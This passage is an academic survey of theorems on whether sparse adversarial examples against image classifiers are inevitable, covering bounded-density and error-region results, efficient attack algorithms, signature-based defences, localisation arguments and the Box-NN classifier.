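Shafahi and colleagues list several possible ways to escape their theorems and accept that very high densities are a real one. A simple example confirms this. Suppose every pixel is darker than mid-grey in one class and brighter in the other. If each class evenly fills its corner of the cube, U is 2ⁿ. A classifier that goes by the majority of pixels makes no errors and withstands changes to just under half of the image. Theorem 3 is consistent with this, because at U = 2ⁿ it gives no information about changes to fewer than 83% of the pixels.

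Later work developed a theory of this exception. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) showed for Euclidean distance that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extended the idea to Hamming distance.

In the extreme case of low-dimensional data, the images of a class lie on a surface inside the cube, so their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class some volume, and then look for adversarial examples near the noisy images.

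This reply is weak for sparse attacks. The noise already changes every pixel, so the theorem would apply only to the noisy images, not the originals. The density also stays very high. A single greyscale image with noise of up to 0.05 in either direction fills a box with sides of 0.1, so U is 10ⁿ and Theorem 3 gives no information at any budget. More images in the class lower U, but it would take exponentially many to bring it down to a useful level.

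A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube and assign labels only in small regions around real images. Shafahi and colleagues object that an adversary could still do damage by pushing images into the "don't know" region. That is a milder failure than a wrong label, and a designer might accept it.

But even with the option to reject an input, the limit in Theorem 3 still applies at twice the distance. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considered a detector that labels the original image correctly and, for any alteration within distance b, either gives the right label or rejects the input. He turned it into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance b/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within b/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search always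 finds one, because the original image is within b/2, and the label is right because every input searched is within b of the original. The search may take an impractical amount of time, but Theorem 3 covers slow classifiers too. In the example with ten classes, this means that for at least 99% of the 32 × 32 images in at least nine of the classes, the detector either rejects the unaltered image or can be made to give a wrong label by changing at most 178 pixels, twice the earlier 89.

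Another option is to shrink the images before classifying them. Shafahi and colleagues think this could help if it neither raises U substantially nor reduces accuracy, and they consider the accuracy condition harder to meet. But Theorem 3 covers every classifier of full-size images, including one that begins by shrinking them, so shrinking cannot beat the theorem's bound and can help only if U is already high for the full-size images. When U is low at full size, neighbouring pixels vary almost independently, so averaging a block of 64 pixels nearly always gives a value close to mid-grey, and the shrunken images have a much higher U.

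The last escape is that adversarial examples might exist but take too much computation to find.

### How the assumptions compare with those of the error-region theorem

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues requires the data distribution itself to be concentrated and the classifier to make some errors on it. Theorem 3 instead uses the concentration of the cube, which is the same for every dataset. It requires the classifier to assign other labels to a large volume of the cube, even if no real image falls there, and the density bound U relates that volume to the data.

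The difference matters for images with correlated pixels. Suppose the pixels of a 32 × 32 greyscale image come in independent pairs, and the two values in a pair never differ by more than 0.1. Theorem 3 formally allows this dependence, but each pair multiplies U by at least 5, so the theorem gives no information about changes to fewer than 919 of the 1,024 pixels. With each pair as one coordinate, the error-region theorem guarantees that, at an error rate of 1%, 99% of images are within 69 pairs, or at most 138 pixels, of an error.

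If U is small, the bounded density also yields a result about errors. An error region with probability ε must have a volume of at least ε/U. By Talagrand's inequality, at most a share U²·exp(−b²/n)/ε of inputs is then safe from b pixel changes. With U = 10 and both ε and γ at 1%, 3.72√n changes are enough, or 119 for a 32 × 32 image. This holds whether or not the pixels are independent.

The budget in the error-region theorem grows without limit, though slowly, as the error rate goes to zero. But the budget in Theorem 3 doesn't depend on the error rate, so higher accuracy brings no protection. Theorem 3 can cover perfect classifiers because it uses the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the output for the altered image with the class of the original.

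Under this definition, a flipped label can be correct. If the classifier gives the true label at every point of the cube, each flip that Theorem 3 guarantees is a real change of class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) treats this as a drawback of such definitions, since a classifier identical to the truth can have a positive robust risk. The theorem is more troubling for a classifier that is perfect only on real images, because the altered image may still look like a cat to people. Diochnos and colleagues mention a stricter definition, under which the output must be wrong for both the original and the altered image. Neither theorem guarantees adversarial examples that meet it.

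Budgets of this size are large enough to change what a picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 100 handwritten digits from MNIST by copying strokes from similar digits of another class. For 55 of them, at least 70% of human raters agreed on a new label. The successful alterations changed a median of 25 pixels, while the budget required to reach 99% under Theorem 3 is at least 65 pixels for images of this size, even with U = 1. An ordinary network's labels matched the raters' new labels on 80% of the relabeled digits. The labels from a network designed to resist sparse changes matched on only 38%, because it often kept the old label after the digit had changed into a different one.

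## Whether the promised perturbations can be found in reasonable time

The theorems so far prove only that errors exist nearby. An adversary still has to find one, and there are about 10¹³⁸ ways to choose 97 pixels from a 32 × 32 image, before choosing their new colours. No computer could try them all, so a defender might hope that the errors are too hard to find.

Someone with unlimited computing power can break any cipher that encrypts long messages with a short key, but cryptography relies on real attackers not having the time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether classifiers could get the same protection. They showed that, for product distributions and Hamming distance, an algorithm can find nearby errors in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

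Computational concentration of measure requires an efficient algorithm that takes almost any input and produces a nearby member of any set that is not too small. The algorithm can access the set only by testing whether a given input belongs to it.

### Why searching nearby fails

The obvious method is to make random small changes until one of them works. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves that this takes exponentially long. Suppose the set contains all strings of 50,176 coin flips with at least half heads, and the input is one standard deviation, or 112 heads, short. If an adversary turns over 260 coins chosen at random, about half will change from heads to tails and half from tails to heads. The chance of a net gain of at least 112 heads is about two in a trillion.

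An adversary who knew the rule would turn tails into heads. To prevent this, Etesami and colleagues chose at random, for each coin, whether heads or tails counts towards the set. Half of all strings are then in the set before any coin is changed. They showed that testing a list of nearby strings, drawn up in advance and of polynomial length, does not noticeably raise the adversary's chance of reaching the set above one half.

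Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help an adversary that tests only strings within the permitted distance. Every answer before the first success is "no", so the adversary could have listed all its tests in advance. An efficient algorithm therefore has to test some strings beyond the permitted distance.

### One coordinate at a time

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's algorithm goes through the coordinates in order, tracking the probability of landing in the error region if the coordinates already settled stay fixed and the rest are redrawn at random. It estimates this probability by filling in the remaining coordinates many times and counting how often the result is an error. Most of these test inputs are far from the original.

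The algorithm uses a threshold τ to decide what to do with each coordinate:

- If some value would raise the running probability by at least τ, it uses the value that raises it most.
- Otherwise, if the original value would lower the running probability by at least τ, it replaces that value with the best one.
- Otherwise, it keeps the original value.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on strings of five coin flips with at least three heads, the input is tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, and τ is 0.2. The running probability of an error starts at 0.5. The first coin can move it by only 0.19 in either direction, so the algorithm keeps the tails, and the probability falls to 0.31. The second coin can also move it by only 0.19, so the algorithm keeps that tails too, and the probability falls to 0.13. The third coin, heads, raises it to 0.25. Heads on the fourth coin would raise it to 0.5, a gain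 of 0.25, so the algorithm changes the tails to heads. The last coin is already heads, so the result has three heads after one change.

The number of replacements stays small because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each replacement made under the first rule raises the running probability by at least τ, and each one made under the second avoids a loss of at least τ. At the other coordinates, the random changes in this probability average zero or more. If the error rate is ε, the expected number of replacements is therefore at most (1 − ε)/τ.

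A large τ would keep the number of replacements low, but the unreplaced coordinates could then lower the running probability more. Their combined effect is like a random walk of up to n steps, each no larger than τ, which typically drifts by about τ√n. If the walk drifts down by ε, the running probability can reach zero, and no later replacement can raise it again. The chance of this is at most exp(−ε²/(2nτ²)), so τ must be somewhat smaller than ε/√n. The number of replacements is then on the order of √n/ε.

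These formulas assume exact running probabilities. Allowing for sampling errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that for any product distribution and any classifier with an error rate of at least ε, the algorithm raises the risk to 1 − γ with an average of at most

(2/ε) · √(n·ln(2/γ))

changes. Its running time is at most on the order of n¹²·ℓ/(εγ)⁵, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to store a coordinate. For 1,024 pixels, with ε and γ both at 1%, that is more than 10⁵⁶ steps. This is only an upper limit, but it shows how far "polynomial" can be from "practical".

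### The connection to collective coin tossing

The method comes from collective coin flipping, a problem in distributed computing. As Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015) describe it in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, n players use private randomness to produce one common random bit, while an adversary takes over some of the players and tries to force the result. If each player's message is a coordinate and the outcome 1 stands for an error, then forcing a 1 by corrupting few players is the same task as causing an error by changing few coordinates.

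In the 1980s, Ben-Or and Linial showed that a majority vote withstands about √n corruptions, even if the adversary chooses whom to corrupt as the messages come in, and conjectured that no protocol can do better. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks proved this for protocols in which each player sends a single bit, and Kalai, Komargodski and Raz later extended the result to longer messages. Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, settled the conjecture, up to logarithmic factors, for protocols with any number of rounds.

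Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could not directly use the attack on longer messages because it takes exponential time and can push the outcome towards only one of the two values, which might be the wrong one. They instead adapted a simpler attack on one-bit messages and let their adversary read each message before deciding whether to replace it.

An example from Haitner and Karidi-Heller shows how much it helps an adversary to read messages before choosing which to change. Each of n players sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 only if nobody sends 0, which happens about 37% of the time. An adversary who must choose which players to corrupt before they speak can raise this to only about 61% by corrupting half of them. An adversary who reads the messages first can guarantee a 1 by replacing the zeros, and on average there is one zero. Someone attacking a classifier has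 the whole input from the start, so the second adversary is the relevant one.

### Reaching the optimal bound

The factor 1/ε makes the first algorithm's guarantee very weak for accurate classifiers. At an error rate of 1% and a target risk of 99%, the formula gives 460√n changes, which is more than n unless the input has over 200,000 coordinates. In general, the algorithm guarantees that the number of changes is a small fraction of n only if ε is well above 1/√n.

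Etesami and colleagues removed this limit by measuring gains as ratios. Their algorithm replaces a coordinate if the best value would multiply the running probability by at least e^λ, or if the original value would divide it by at least that much. In the five-coin example, a third tails would have lowered the running probability from 0.13 to zero, and the first algorithm would have kept it because the drop is less than 0.2. The new algorithm always replaces a value that would lower the probability to zero, because that drop is infinitely large as a ratio.

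To count the replacements, they follow the logarithm of the running probability, which has to rise from ln ε to 0. Each replacement contributes at least λ, while chance movements cost at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. The expected number of replacements T therefore satisfies

λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

and the best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n·ln(1/ε)). This is exactly twice the earlier limit on the average distance to an error. The table compares the limits for a 224 × 224 image with independent pixels. The figures for the first algorithm are for a target risk of 99%, and those for the second assume exact running probabilities.

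| Error rate | Average distance to an error | Average changes, Etesami and colleagues | Average changes, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 132 | 264 | 2,062 |
| 10% | 240 | 481 | 10,312 |
| 1% | 340 | 680 | no information |
| 0.01% | 481 | 961 | no information |

Their main theorem covers individual inputs as well as averages. For any product distribution and any set of probability at least ε, the algorithm moves all but a share γ of inputs into the set with on the order of √(n·ln(1/(εγ))) changes, in time polynomial in n/(εγ). With exact running probabilities, their tail bound again gives twice the budget from Talagrand's inequality, or 194 pixels instead of 97 for a 32 × 32 image with ε and γ at 1%. (Where the proof sets the budget, it multiplies two logarithms that should be added, but the tail bound supports the theorem.)

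Very small probabilities are hard to estimate by sampling, so the actual algorithm stops if the running probability falls below a threshold. The proof shows that this rarely happens. At an error rate of 1% on 1,024 pixels, the algorithm must at first detect relative changes of about a tenth in a probability of 1%, which takes at least 10,000 tests for each colour it considers. A whole image could take tens of millions of tests, which is feasible if each test only involves running a classifier.

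### Other distances

Etesami and colleagues used a reduction to extend the result to other spaces. They translate a point into coin flips, run the algorithm on the flips and translate the answer back. The number of heads in n coin flips approximately follows a normal distribution, so n² coins can represent n normally distributed coordinates, with n coins for each. Turning over one coin moves a coordinate by about 1/√n. The algorithm turns over on the order of n coins, so the sizes of all the changes add up to a total on the order of √n.

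For Euclidean distance, the reduction is less efficient. It finds errors at a distance of n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, although errors exist at a distance that does not grow with n. A similar result holds for points on a sphere.

### What the algorithm needs

The algorithm must draw random values for the remaining coordinates and test whether an input is an error. This test is a serious obstacle for photographs, because only a person can supply the true label of a new picture. The algorithm would need millions of such judgements, mostly on pictures that it has partly filled in at random.

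The obstacle disappears if the adversary only wants to change the classifier's output. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that their attack works for this goal too, and testing for success then requires only the classifier.

Dependent pixels are a harder problem. Etesami and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent coordinates, but there each new coordinate is drawn to fit the ones before it, including any replacements. In the earlier example where a single toss decides whether all 784 coins show heads or tails, replacing the first coin changes all the others, so one replacement changes the string in 784 places. For a photograph, the result could likewise be an entirely different picture. The number of replacements limits the distance from the original input only when the coordinates are independent. Etesami and colleagues therefore say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers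 for images.

The density bound U makes it possible to avoid the dependence between pixels. As in Theorem 3 of Shafahi and colleagues, the target is all inputs that the classifier does not label "cat", but the algorithm is run on uniform noise, whose pixels are independent and easy to sample. If it fails on at most a share γ/U of the noise, it fails on at most a share γ of cat images. The number of changes still depends on U only through its logarithm, but the guaranteed running time now grows with a power of U. This is manageable for U = 10 but useless for the nearly noise-like greyscale class described earlier, where U was about 10²¹⁹.

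The assumptions fit attacks on training data much better, because each coordinate is a whole training example and learning theory usually assumes that examples are independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that an adversary can replace on the order of √m of m examples with other correctly labeled ones and make an error on a chosen input almost certain, if the error already had some constant probability. Checking whether the attack worked requires no human judgement beyond the label of the chosen input, but each check requires retraining the classifier.

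### When computational hardness does protect a classifier

For some dependent inputs, the defender's hope is justified. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows how to protect any vulnerable classifier by changing the data it receives. Each input comes with a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The classifier checks the signature first and, if it is invalid, reports tampering instead of giving a label.

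An adversary who alters the input now needs a valid signature for the altered version. With unlimited time, the adversary could find one by trying every possible signature, and because signatures are short, inserting it would change only a few more bits. An efficient adversary cannot do this. Each input includes a public key, so the adversary could try to replace it with one of its own, but Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code, which lets the classifier recover the original unless the adversary changes a constant fraction of all n bits.

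An adversary with unlimited time may therefore need far fewer than √n changes, while an efficient one gains almost nothing even when allowed a number of changes proportional to n. This does not contradict the algorithms for product distributions, because a signature depends on the input it signs, so the coordinates are not independent.

The construction assumes that exponentially hard one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it. The classifier must also be allowed to reject inputs. Garg and colleagues gave a second construction that always outputs one of two labels. An efficient adversary almost never succeeds against it, while one with unlimited computation succeeds about half the time. This construction repeats the signature many times so that the adversary cannot replace every copy, but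 it works only for a specially designed learning problem.

They also proved a converse. If inputs are easy to sample and a classifier is more robust against efficient adversaries than against unlimited ones, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, must be hard even on average. Any defence of this kind therefore depends on an unproved hardness assumption.

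Computational hardness can also hurt the defender. Again under computational assumptions, Bubeck and colleagues, and separately Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, designed learning problems for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient learner can find them. Garg and colleagues added digital signatures to such a problem. Every efficient learner then produces a classifier that an adversary with unlimited computing power can break, although there is a classifier that resists efficient adversaries.

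Ordinary photographs have no digital signatures. A defender who controls the cameras could add them, but a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, so signatures don't help with pictures from unknown sources. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness could protect image classifiers in practice.

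## The reply that image classes fill too little of the space

Theorem 3 of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees sparse adversarial examples only for classes that spread over enough of the cube of possible inputs. Random static almost never looks like a cat, so cat photographs may fill too little of the cube for the guarantee to apply. Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal developed this reply, first for Euclidean distance in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and then for Hamming distance in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a small part of the cube, and that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are far enough apart.

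### Localised distributions

Pal and colleagues call a distribution on the cube localised, with constants C, s and δ, if the cube contains a region S such that

- a random input from the distribution lands in S with probability at least 1 − δ, and
- the volume of S is at most C·exp(−s).

Localisation is a matter of degree. Every distribution meets the definition with C = 1 and s = 0, since S can be the whole cube. The property is interesting when δ is small and s is large, ideally growing in proportion to the number of coordinates n. Pal and colleagues first called such distributions "concentrated", but changed the term to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Concentration of measure is a claim about every set of probability one half and depends on the choice of distance, whereas showing that a distribution is localised takes only a single small region and doesn't involve distance.

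Each channel value in a stored photograph has only 256 possible levels, so any collection of stored images has zero volume and would count as perfectly localised. For stored images, volume should therefore mean the share of all possible stored images that a region contains. Talagrand's inequality also holds under this definition, so the theorem below still holds.

### A robust classifier needs a class of small volume

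Suppose a classifier is safe, in the sense of Theorem 3, against b changed coordinates on all but a fraction δ of inputs. Then at least one class has probability at least 1 − δ on a region of volume at most C·exp(−b²/n). The proof adds one step to the proof of Theorem 3.

The unsafe share of all inputs is a weighted average of the classes' unsafe shares, so at least one class, say "cat", has an unsafe share of at most δ. Its safe images make up at least 1 − δ of the class and lie in S, the region of points more than b changes from any other label. The earlier argument from Talagrand's inequality shows that S has volume at most C·exp(−b²/n), where 1/C is the volume of the part of the cube that the classifier does not label "cat".

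C is at most 2 if the label "cat" takes up no more than half of the cube. If the label takes up nearly all of it, C is very large and the theorem rightly gives no information. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* gives the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is right 95% of the time, and no alteration can change its answer, however widely the dog pictures are spread.

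With K equally common classes, every class has an unsafe share of at most Kδ, so the argument can cover all of them at once. This bound is weak when K is large. ImageNet's standard task has 1,000 classes, so Kδ is below 1 only if the classifier fails on fewer than one image in a thousand. But because the average unsafe share is at most δ, at least half of the classes have an unsafe share of at most 2δ.

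The two theorems use the bound on the safe region in opposite directions. Shafahi and colleagues multiply the volume of the safe region by the density bound U to conclude that the safe share of a widely spread class must be small. Pal and colleagues assume that the safe share is close to 1 and conclude that the class cannot be widely spread. Researchers have therefore used the same inequality both to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable and to argue that they might be avoidable. The two sides differ on the factual question of how much of the cube real classes fill.

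Running the argument in this direction has one advantage, because it uses the volume that holds nearly all of a class instead of the class's highest density. Suppose half of a class fills the cube evenly and the other half sits in one tiny spot. U is then enormous, and Theorem 3 may give no information at any budget. But a region that holds 99% of this class must take up at least 98% of the cube. For 32 × 32 images, the theorem of Pal and colleagues then shows that a classifier cannot keep 99% of the class safe from 28 changed pixels if it assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube.

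The Euclidean proof has the same structure but uses a different inequality. Safe images lie at least a distance r inside the region labelled "cat". The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a result about the volumes of sums of sets, shows that removing a layer of thickness r from a region inside a ball of radius 1 leaves at most a fraction (1 − r)ⁿ of the region's volume. For n = 784 and r = 0.1, that is about 10⁻³⁶. The proof assumes that images are far enough from the edge of the space that no small perturbation can leave it. The Hamming version needed Talagrand's inequality because this assumption is no use for sparse attacks, where turning a single pixel white already takes an image to the edge of the cube.

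### The argument from human vision

People can still recognise a photograph after a few of its pixels change. Pal and colleagues take this to show that a classifier robust to sparse changes exists for ImageNet, which by their theorem means that ImageNet is localised. They add that the constants for the human classifier are unknown.

Those constants largely determine whether the bound restricts a class's volume. With C = 2, the bound is below 1 only if b is more than about 0.83√n, which is 187 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. If we know only that people still classify an image correctly after any ten pixels change, the bound is 1.996 times the volume of the cube, which is no restriction. If they could do so after any change to 1% of the pixels, or 502, nearly all of a class would have to fit into about 1.3% of the cube. For any change to 10% of the pixels, that fraction would fall to about 2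 × 10⁻²¹⁸.

That last number is less overwhelming than it looks, because the nearly noise-like greyscale class described earlier, in which every pixel only has to avoid the brightest 1% of the range, would satisfy it. It is also far from clear that people could still classify a photograph correctly after changes to any 10% of its pixels, since an adversary with 5,018 pixels could paste in a 70 × 70 picture of another animal.

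The direct evidence from handwritten digits does not help the argument. In the experiment by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described earlier, changing a median of 25 pixels was enough to make people give more than half of the digits a new label. At 25 pixels, the theorem's limit on the volume of an MNIST class is still 90% of the cube. So people's labels for MNIST digits begin to change at about the same number of changed pixels at which the theorem begins to give any information.

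A shorter argument supports the conclusion better and needs no assumption about robustness. People label nearly all cat photographs correctly, so nearly all of these photographs lie in the region of the cube that people would call "cat". People would call hardly any random static "cat", so this region is tiny. Pal and colleagues also remark that a randomly drawn 224 × 224 image is extremely unlikely to be a natural one. The shorter argument doesn't give the size of the region, which researchers have to estimate from data.

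A few altered pixels rarely cause a person to misread a photograph. If people can withstand b changed pixels on nearly every photograph, then a robust classifier exists at that budget, and no theorem can show that sparse adversarial examples are inevitable there. Localisation would then partly explain why such a classifier exists, but one can accept that it exists without knowing how much of the space the image classes fill.

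At budgets of several hundred pixels, nobody has shown that people are robust.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* also cites human vision as evidence against the error-region theorem. People sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, so their error rate is above zero, yet small Euclidean perturbations rarely seem to fool them. Pal and colleagues infer that the analysis by Mahloujifar and colleagues has some slack. But the theorem holds for every error region in a concentrated space, so human robustness would instead suggest that images of digits are not concentrated in the required way. It is also unclear what counts as a human error on an ambiguous digit, because the true label is usually whatever people say it is. Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by letting an image's label be partly random, whereas an error region requires every image to have one correct label.

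### Small volume is not enough

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region, and then no classifier could tell them apart.

Classes that barely overlap can also be hard to attack. In an example from the Euclidean paper, pixel values run from −1 to 1. The first pixel is almost exactly mid-grey in every image of one class, the second pixel is almost exactly mid-grey in every image of the other, and all remaining pixels are random. Both classes can have arbitrarily small volume. An adversary who can move images by a Euclidean distance r succeeds against a suitable classifier on only a fraction of about 2r of them.

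In the same problem under Hamming distance, no classifier can withstand one changed pixel on more than half of the images, although an ordinary classifier could sort the unaltered ones almost perfectly. Each image in the first class can be paired with an image in the second class that matches it in every pixel after the second. The adversary can copy the grey pixel that each image lacks from its partner, which makes the two images identical. Any label the classifier then gives is wrong for one of the pair.

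The missing condition is separation, measured in the distance that the adversary uses. A set of classes is strongly localised at budget b, with constants δ and γ, if each class k has a set S_k such that

- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of class k, and
- at most a share γ of class k lies within 2b changes of the sets belonging to the other classes.

Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then keeps all but a share δ + γ of inputs safe from up to b changes. Their classifier outputs k at every point that is within b changes of S_k and not within b changes of any other class's set. Elsewhere it can output anything. If an adversary changes up to b coordinates of an image in S_k that is more than 2b changes from every other set, the altered image is still within b changes of S_k. It cannot be within b changes of another class's set, because the original would then have been within 2b changes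 of that set. So the classifier still outputs k. The only images at risk are those outside S_k, at most a share δ of the class, and those within 2b changes of another set, at most a share γ.

The proof works for any distance and relies on the separation between the sets, not their volume. Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, and small volume then follows from the first theorem. Localisation therefore looks more like a consequence of robustness than a cause of it.

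When Pal and colleagues first proved the Euclidean version, they suspected that a cleverer construction might need a gap of only b instead of 2b. This is impossible for Hamming distance. Suppose each of two classes consists of one picture, the pictures differ in 15 pixels, and the adversary may change 10. Copying seven of those 15 pixels from the second picture into the first gives a picture that differs from the first in seven pixels and from the second in eight. Whatever label the classifier gives this picture, the adversary can fool it on one of the two classes.

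They argue that photographs are probably well separated, because a slightly altered dog does not look like a cat. They also grant that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complicated that no practical method finds the classifier. Where the boundary lies can matter even in simple problems. In another of their examples, inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point, and the other fills the rest of the sphere evenly. The classifier they analyse has its boundary at the edge of the small class, so moving an input by 0.1 radians can fool it on every member of that class. A boundary at 0.7 radians would protect nearly all of both classes against moves of up to 0.6 radians, because in 100 dimensions less than half a percent of the large class lies within 1.3 radians of the point.

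### A class that fills a smaller cube

Suppose the n pixels of a greyscale class are independent and uniform between 0 and a, where a is less than 1. The class evenly fills a cube with side a, so its volume is aⁿ and its density bound U is 1/aⁿ. Pal and colleagues use this family to compare localisation with concentration of measure, and it also shows how widely their reply applies.

Putting U into Theorem 3 gives a positive guarantee only for budgets above

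√(n²·ln(1/a) + n·ln 2)

For a = 1/2 and n = 784, the theorem gives no information about changes to 653 pixels (83% of the image) or fewer. For a below 1/e (about 0.37), the threshold is larger than n, so the theorem gives no information at any budget. The table compares this threshold with the budget from the error-region theorem, which is 3.03√n for a 1% error rate and a 99% target risk.

| Side a | Share of the cube filled, 784 pixels | Bounded density: first budget with any guarantee | Error region: budget for 99% risk at 1% error |
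|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 2,600 | 82 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻³⁶ | 256 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 10⁻⁹⁸ | 422 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻²³⁶ | 654 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 10⁻³¹² | 751 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 10⁻⁴¹⁰ | none | 85 |

The same calculation works for any class that evenly fills a region of volume exp(−λn), whatever its shape. The threshold is then about n√λ, so it grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

Pal and colleagues give an example of two classes that fill small cubes at opposite corners of the space, each with a density of eⁿ. They say the guarantee is empty for budgets up to √n, but by their formula, it is empty at that density even if the adversary may change every pixel.

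The last column of the table does not change because Hamming distance counts how many pixels differ, regardless of how much. Shrinking every pixel's range by the same factor therefore leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. The class is still a product distribution, and Pal and colleagues note that its concentration function is at most 2·exp(−b²/n) for every value of a. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such a class, 99% of the class is within 85 pixels of an error, even if the class fills only 10⁻⁴¹⁰ of the cube.

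Separation between classes does not protect a classifier either. In the earlier problem, one class has only dark pixels and the other only bright ones, so a majority vote of the 784 pixels withstands 391 changes. But if a trained network misclassifies 1% of the dark images, an adversary can turn 99% of the dark images into misclassified ones by changing at most 85 pixels in each, without making any pixel bright. The altered images are still clearly dark, so their true label has not changed.

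For even half of the dark images to be safe from 391 changes, the network's error rate on them would have to be below about one in 10⁸⁴. An easily described robust classifier exists for this problem, but every classifier with an error rate high enough for a test to detect is fragile. Localisation therefore undermines the argument from the bounded-density theorem but does not affect the error-region theorem.

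The error-region theorem fails for a different reason, because pixels depend on one another. Suppose a class consists of slightly noisy copies of 100 basic pictures, all equally common, and any two of these pictures differ clearly in more than 200 pixels. A classifier could be wrong on every copy of one picture and right everywhere else. Its error rate would be 1%, but the other 99% of images would be more than 200 pixel changes from any error. This class is also localised, but its protection comes from the wide gaps between its clusters. To answer both theorems, a supporter of the second view has to show that photographs have small volume and that they are not concentrated under Hamming distance.

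### Box-NN

Pal and colleagues used their theory to build a classifier called Box-NN, short for "box nearest neighbours". It stores a list of labelled boxes. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, so it is a rectangular block in the space of images with its sides parallel to the axes. The Hamming distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, because those are exactly the pixels that must change to bring the image into the box. Box-NN gives an image the label of the nearest box.

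Boxes make sparse attacks easy to analyze. Finding the fewest pixel changes that move an image into a complicated set can be very hard, but for a box it takes one pass over the pixels. The images within b changes of a box form a union of larger boxes, each of which lets some set of b pixels take any value.

The simple distance gives an exact certificate, a proof that no alteration up to a certain size can change the label. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel raises d₁ by at most one and lowers d₂ by at most one, so it narrows the gap between them by at most two. The label therefore cannot change if the adversary alters fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels. If an image is 40 pixels from the nearest "7" box and 67 from the nearest box with any other label, altering 13 or fewer pixels cannot change its label.

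Training the boxes should make the certificates of correctly labelled images as large as possible. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a count of pixels does not change when a box's limits move slightly. Pal and colleagues therefore replaced the count with the total amount by which pixels exceed their limits. They also replaced the minimum over boxes with a smooth average that favours the nearest ones, so that each training step adjusts many boxes instead of one or two. They capped the certificates at 50 to stop a few very distant boxes from dominating, and started from boxes that reach 0.1 in each direction around randomly chosen training images.

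They measured success by the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which at least half of the test images still have certified correct labels. Box-NN reached 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for the best earlier method in their comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures of the same size, it reached 22, compared with 16 for the only earlier method they included. However, when very few pixels may change, some of the earlier methods certify more images than Box-NN does.

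These results show that boxes work well for sparse certificates, but the results are only a weak test of the theory behind them. Even a classifier that withstood 22 changes on almost every image would not show that the classes are localised, because with C = 2 the theorem's bound on volume for 22 changes is still larger than the volume of the whole cube.

Box-NN has not been extended beyond small greyscale pictures. Pal and colleagues report that training becomes harder on more complicated datasets, mainly, they think, because the boxes must line up with the pixel axes. This is probably a problem because such a box limits each pixel separately. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel is often dark or bright throughout a group of similar digits. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, in any pose and light, and shifting it sideways by a few pixels can change most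 of the pixel values. A box wide enough to cover those variations would also include many pictures of other things, while covering them with narrow boxes would take an extremely large number of boxes. Pal and colleagues hope to use more flexible shapes, though the distances would take longer to compute.

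## The view that the classifier's own geometry makes perturbations sparse

Both sides of the dispute so far argue about where images lie in the space of possible inputs. A third explanation considers only how a neural network divides that space. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that networks divide it into a few labelled regions with piecewise flat boundaries. In a network with m classes, changing about m coordinates should then be enough to give any input any label, whatever the distribution of the inputs. With the 10 classes of handwritten digits, they expect about 10 of the 784 pixels to change. The error-region theorem gives a limit of 85 changed pixels when the pixels are independent and the error rate is 1%.

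### Objections to concentration arguments

Shamir and colleagues raise three objections to explanations based on concentration of measure. First, these explanations cover only untargeted attacks, in which the adversary accepts any wrong label. An input near the edge of its region probably has only one other region close by, so the adversary cannot choose the new label. Second, the explanations require each class to take up a large share of the space. Third, the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that receive its label, so they could all lie far inside the class's region even if most other points in it are near the edge.

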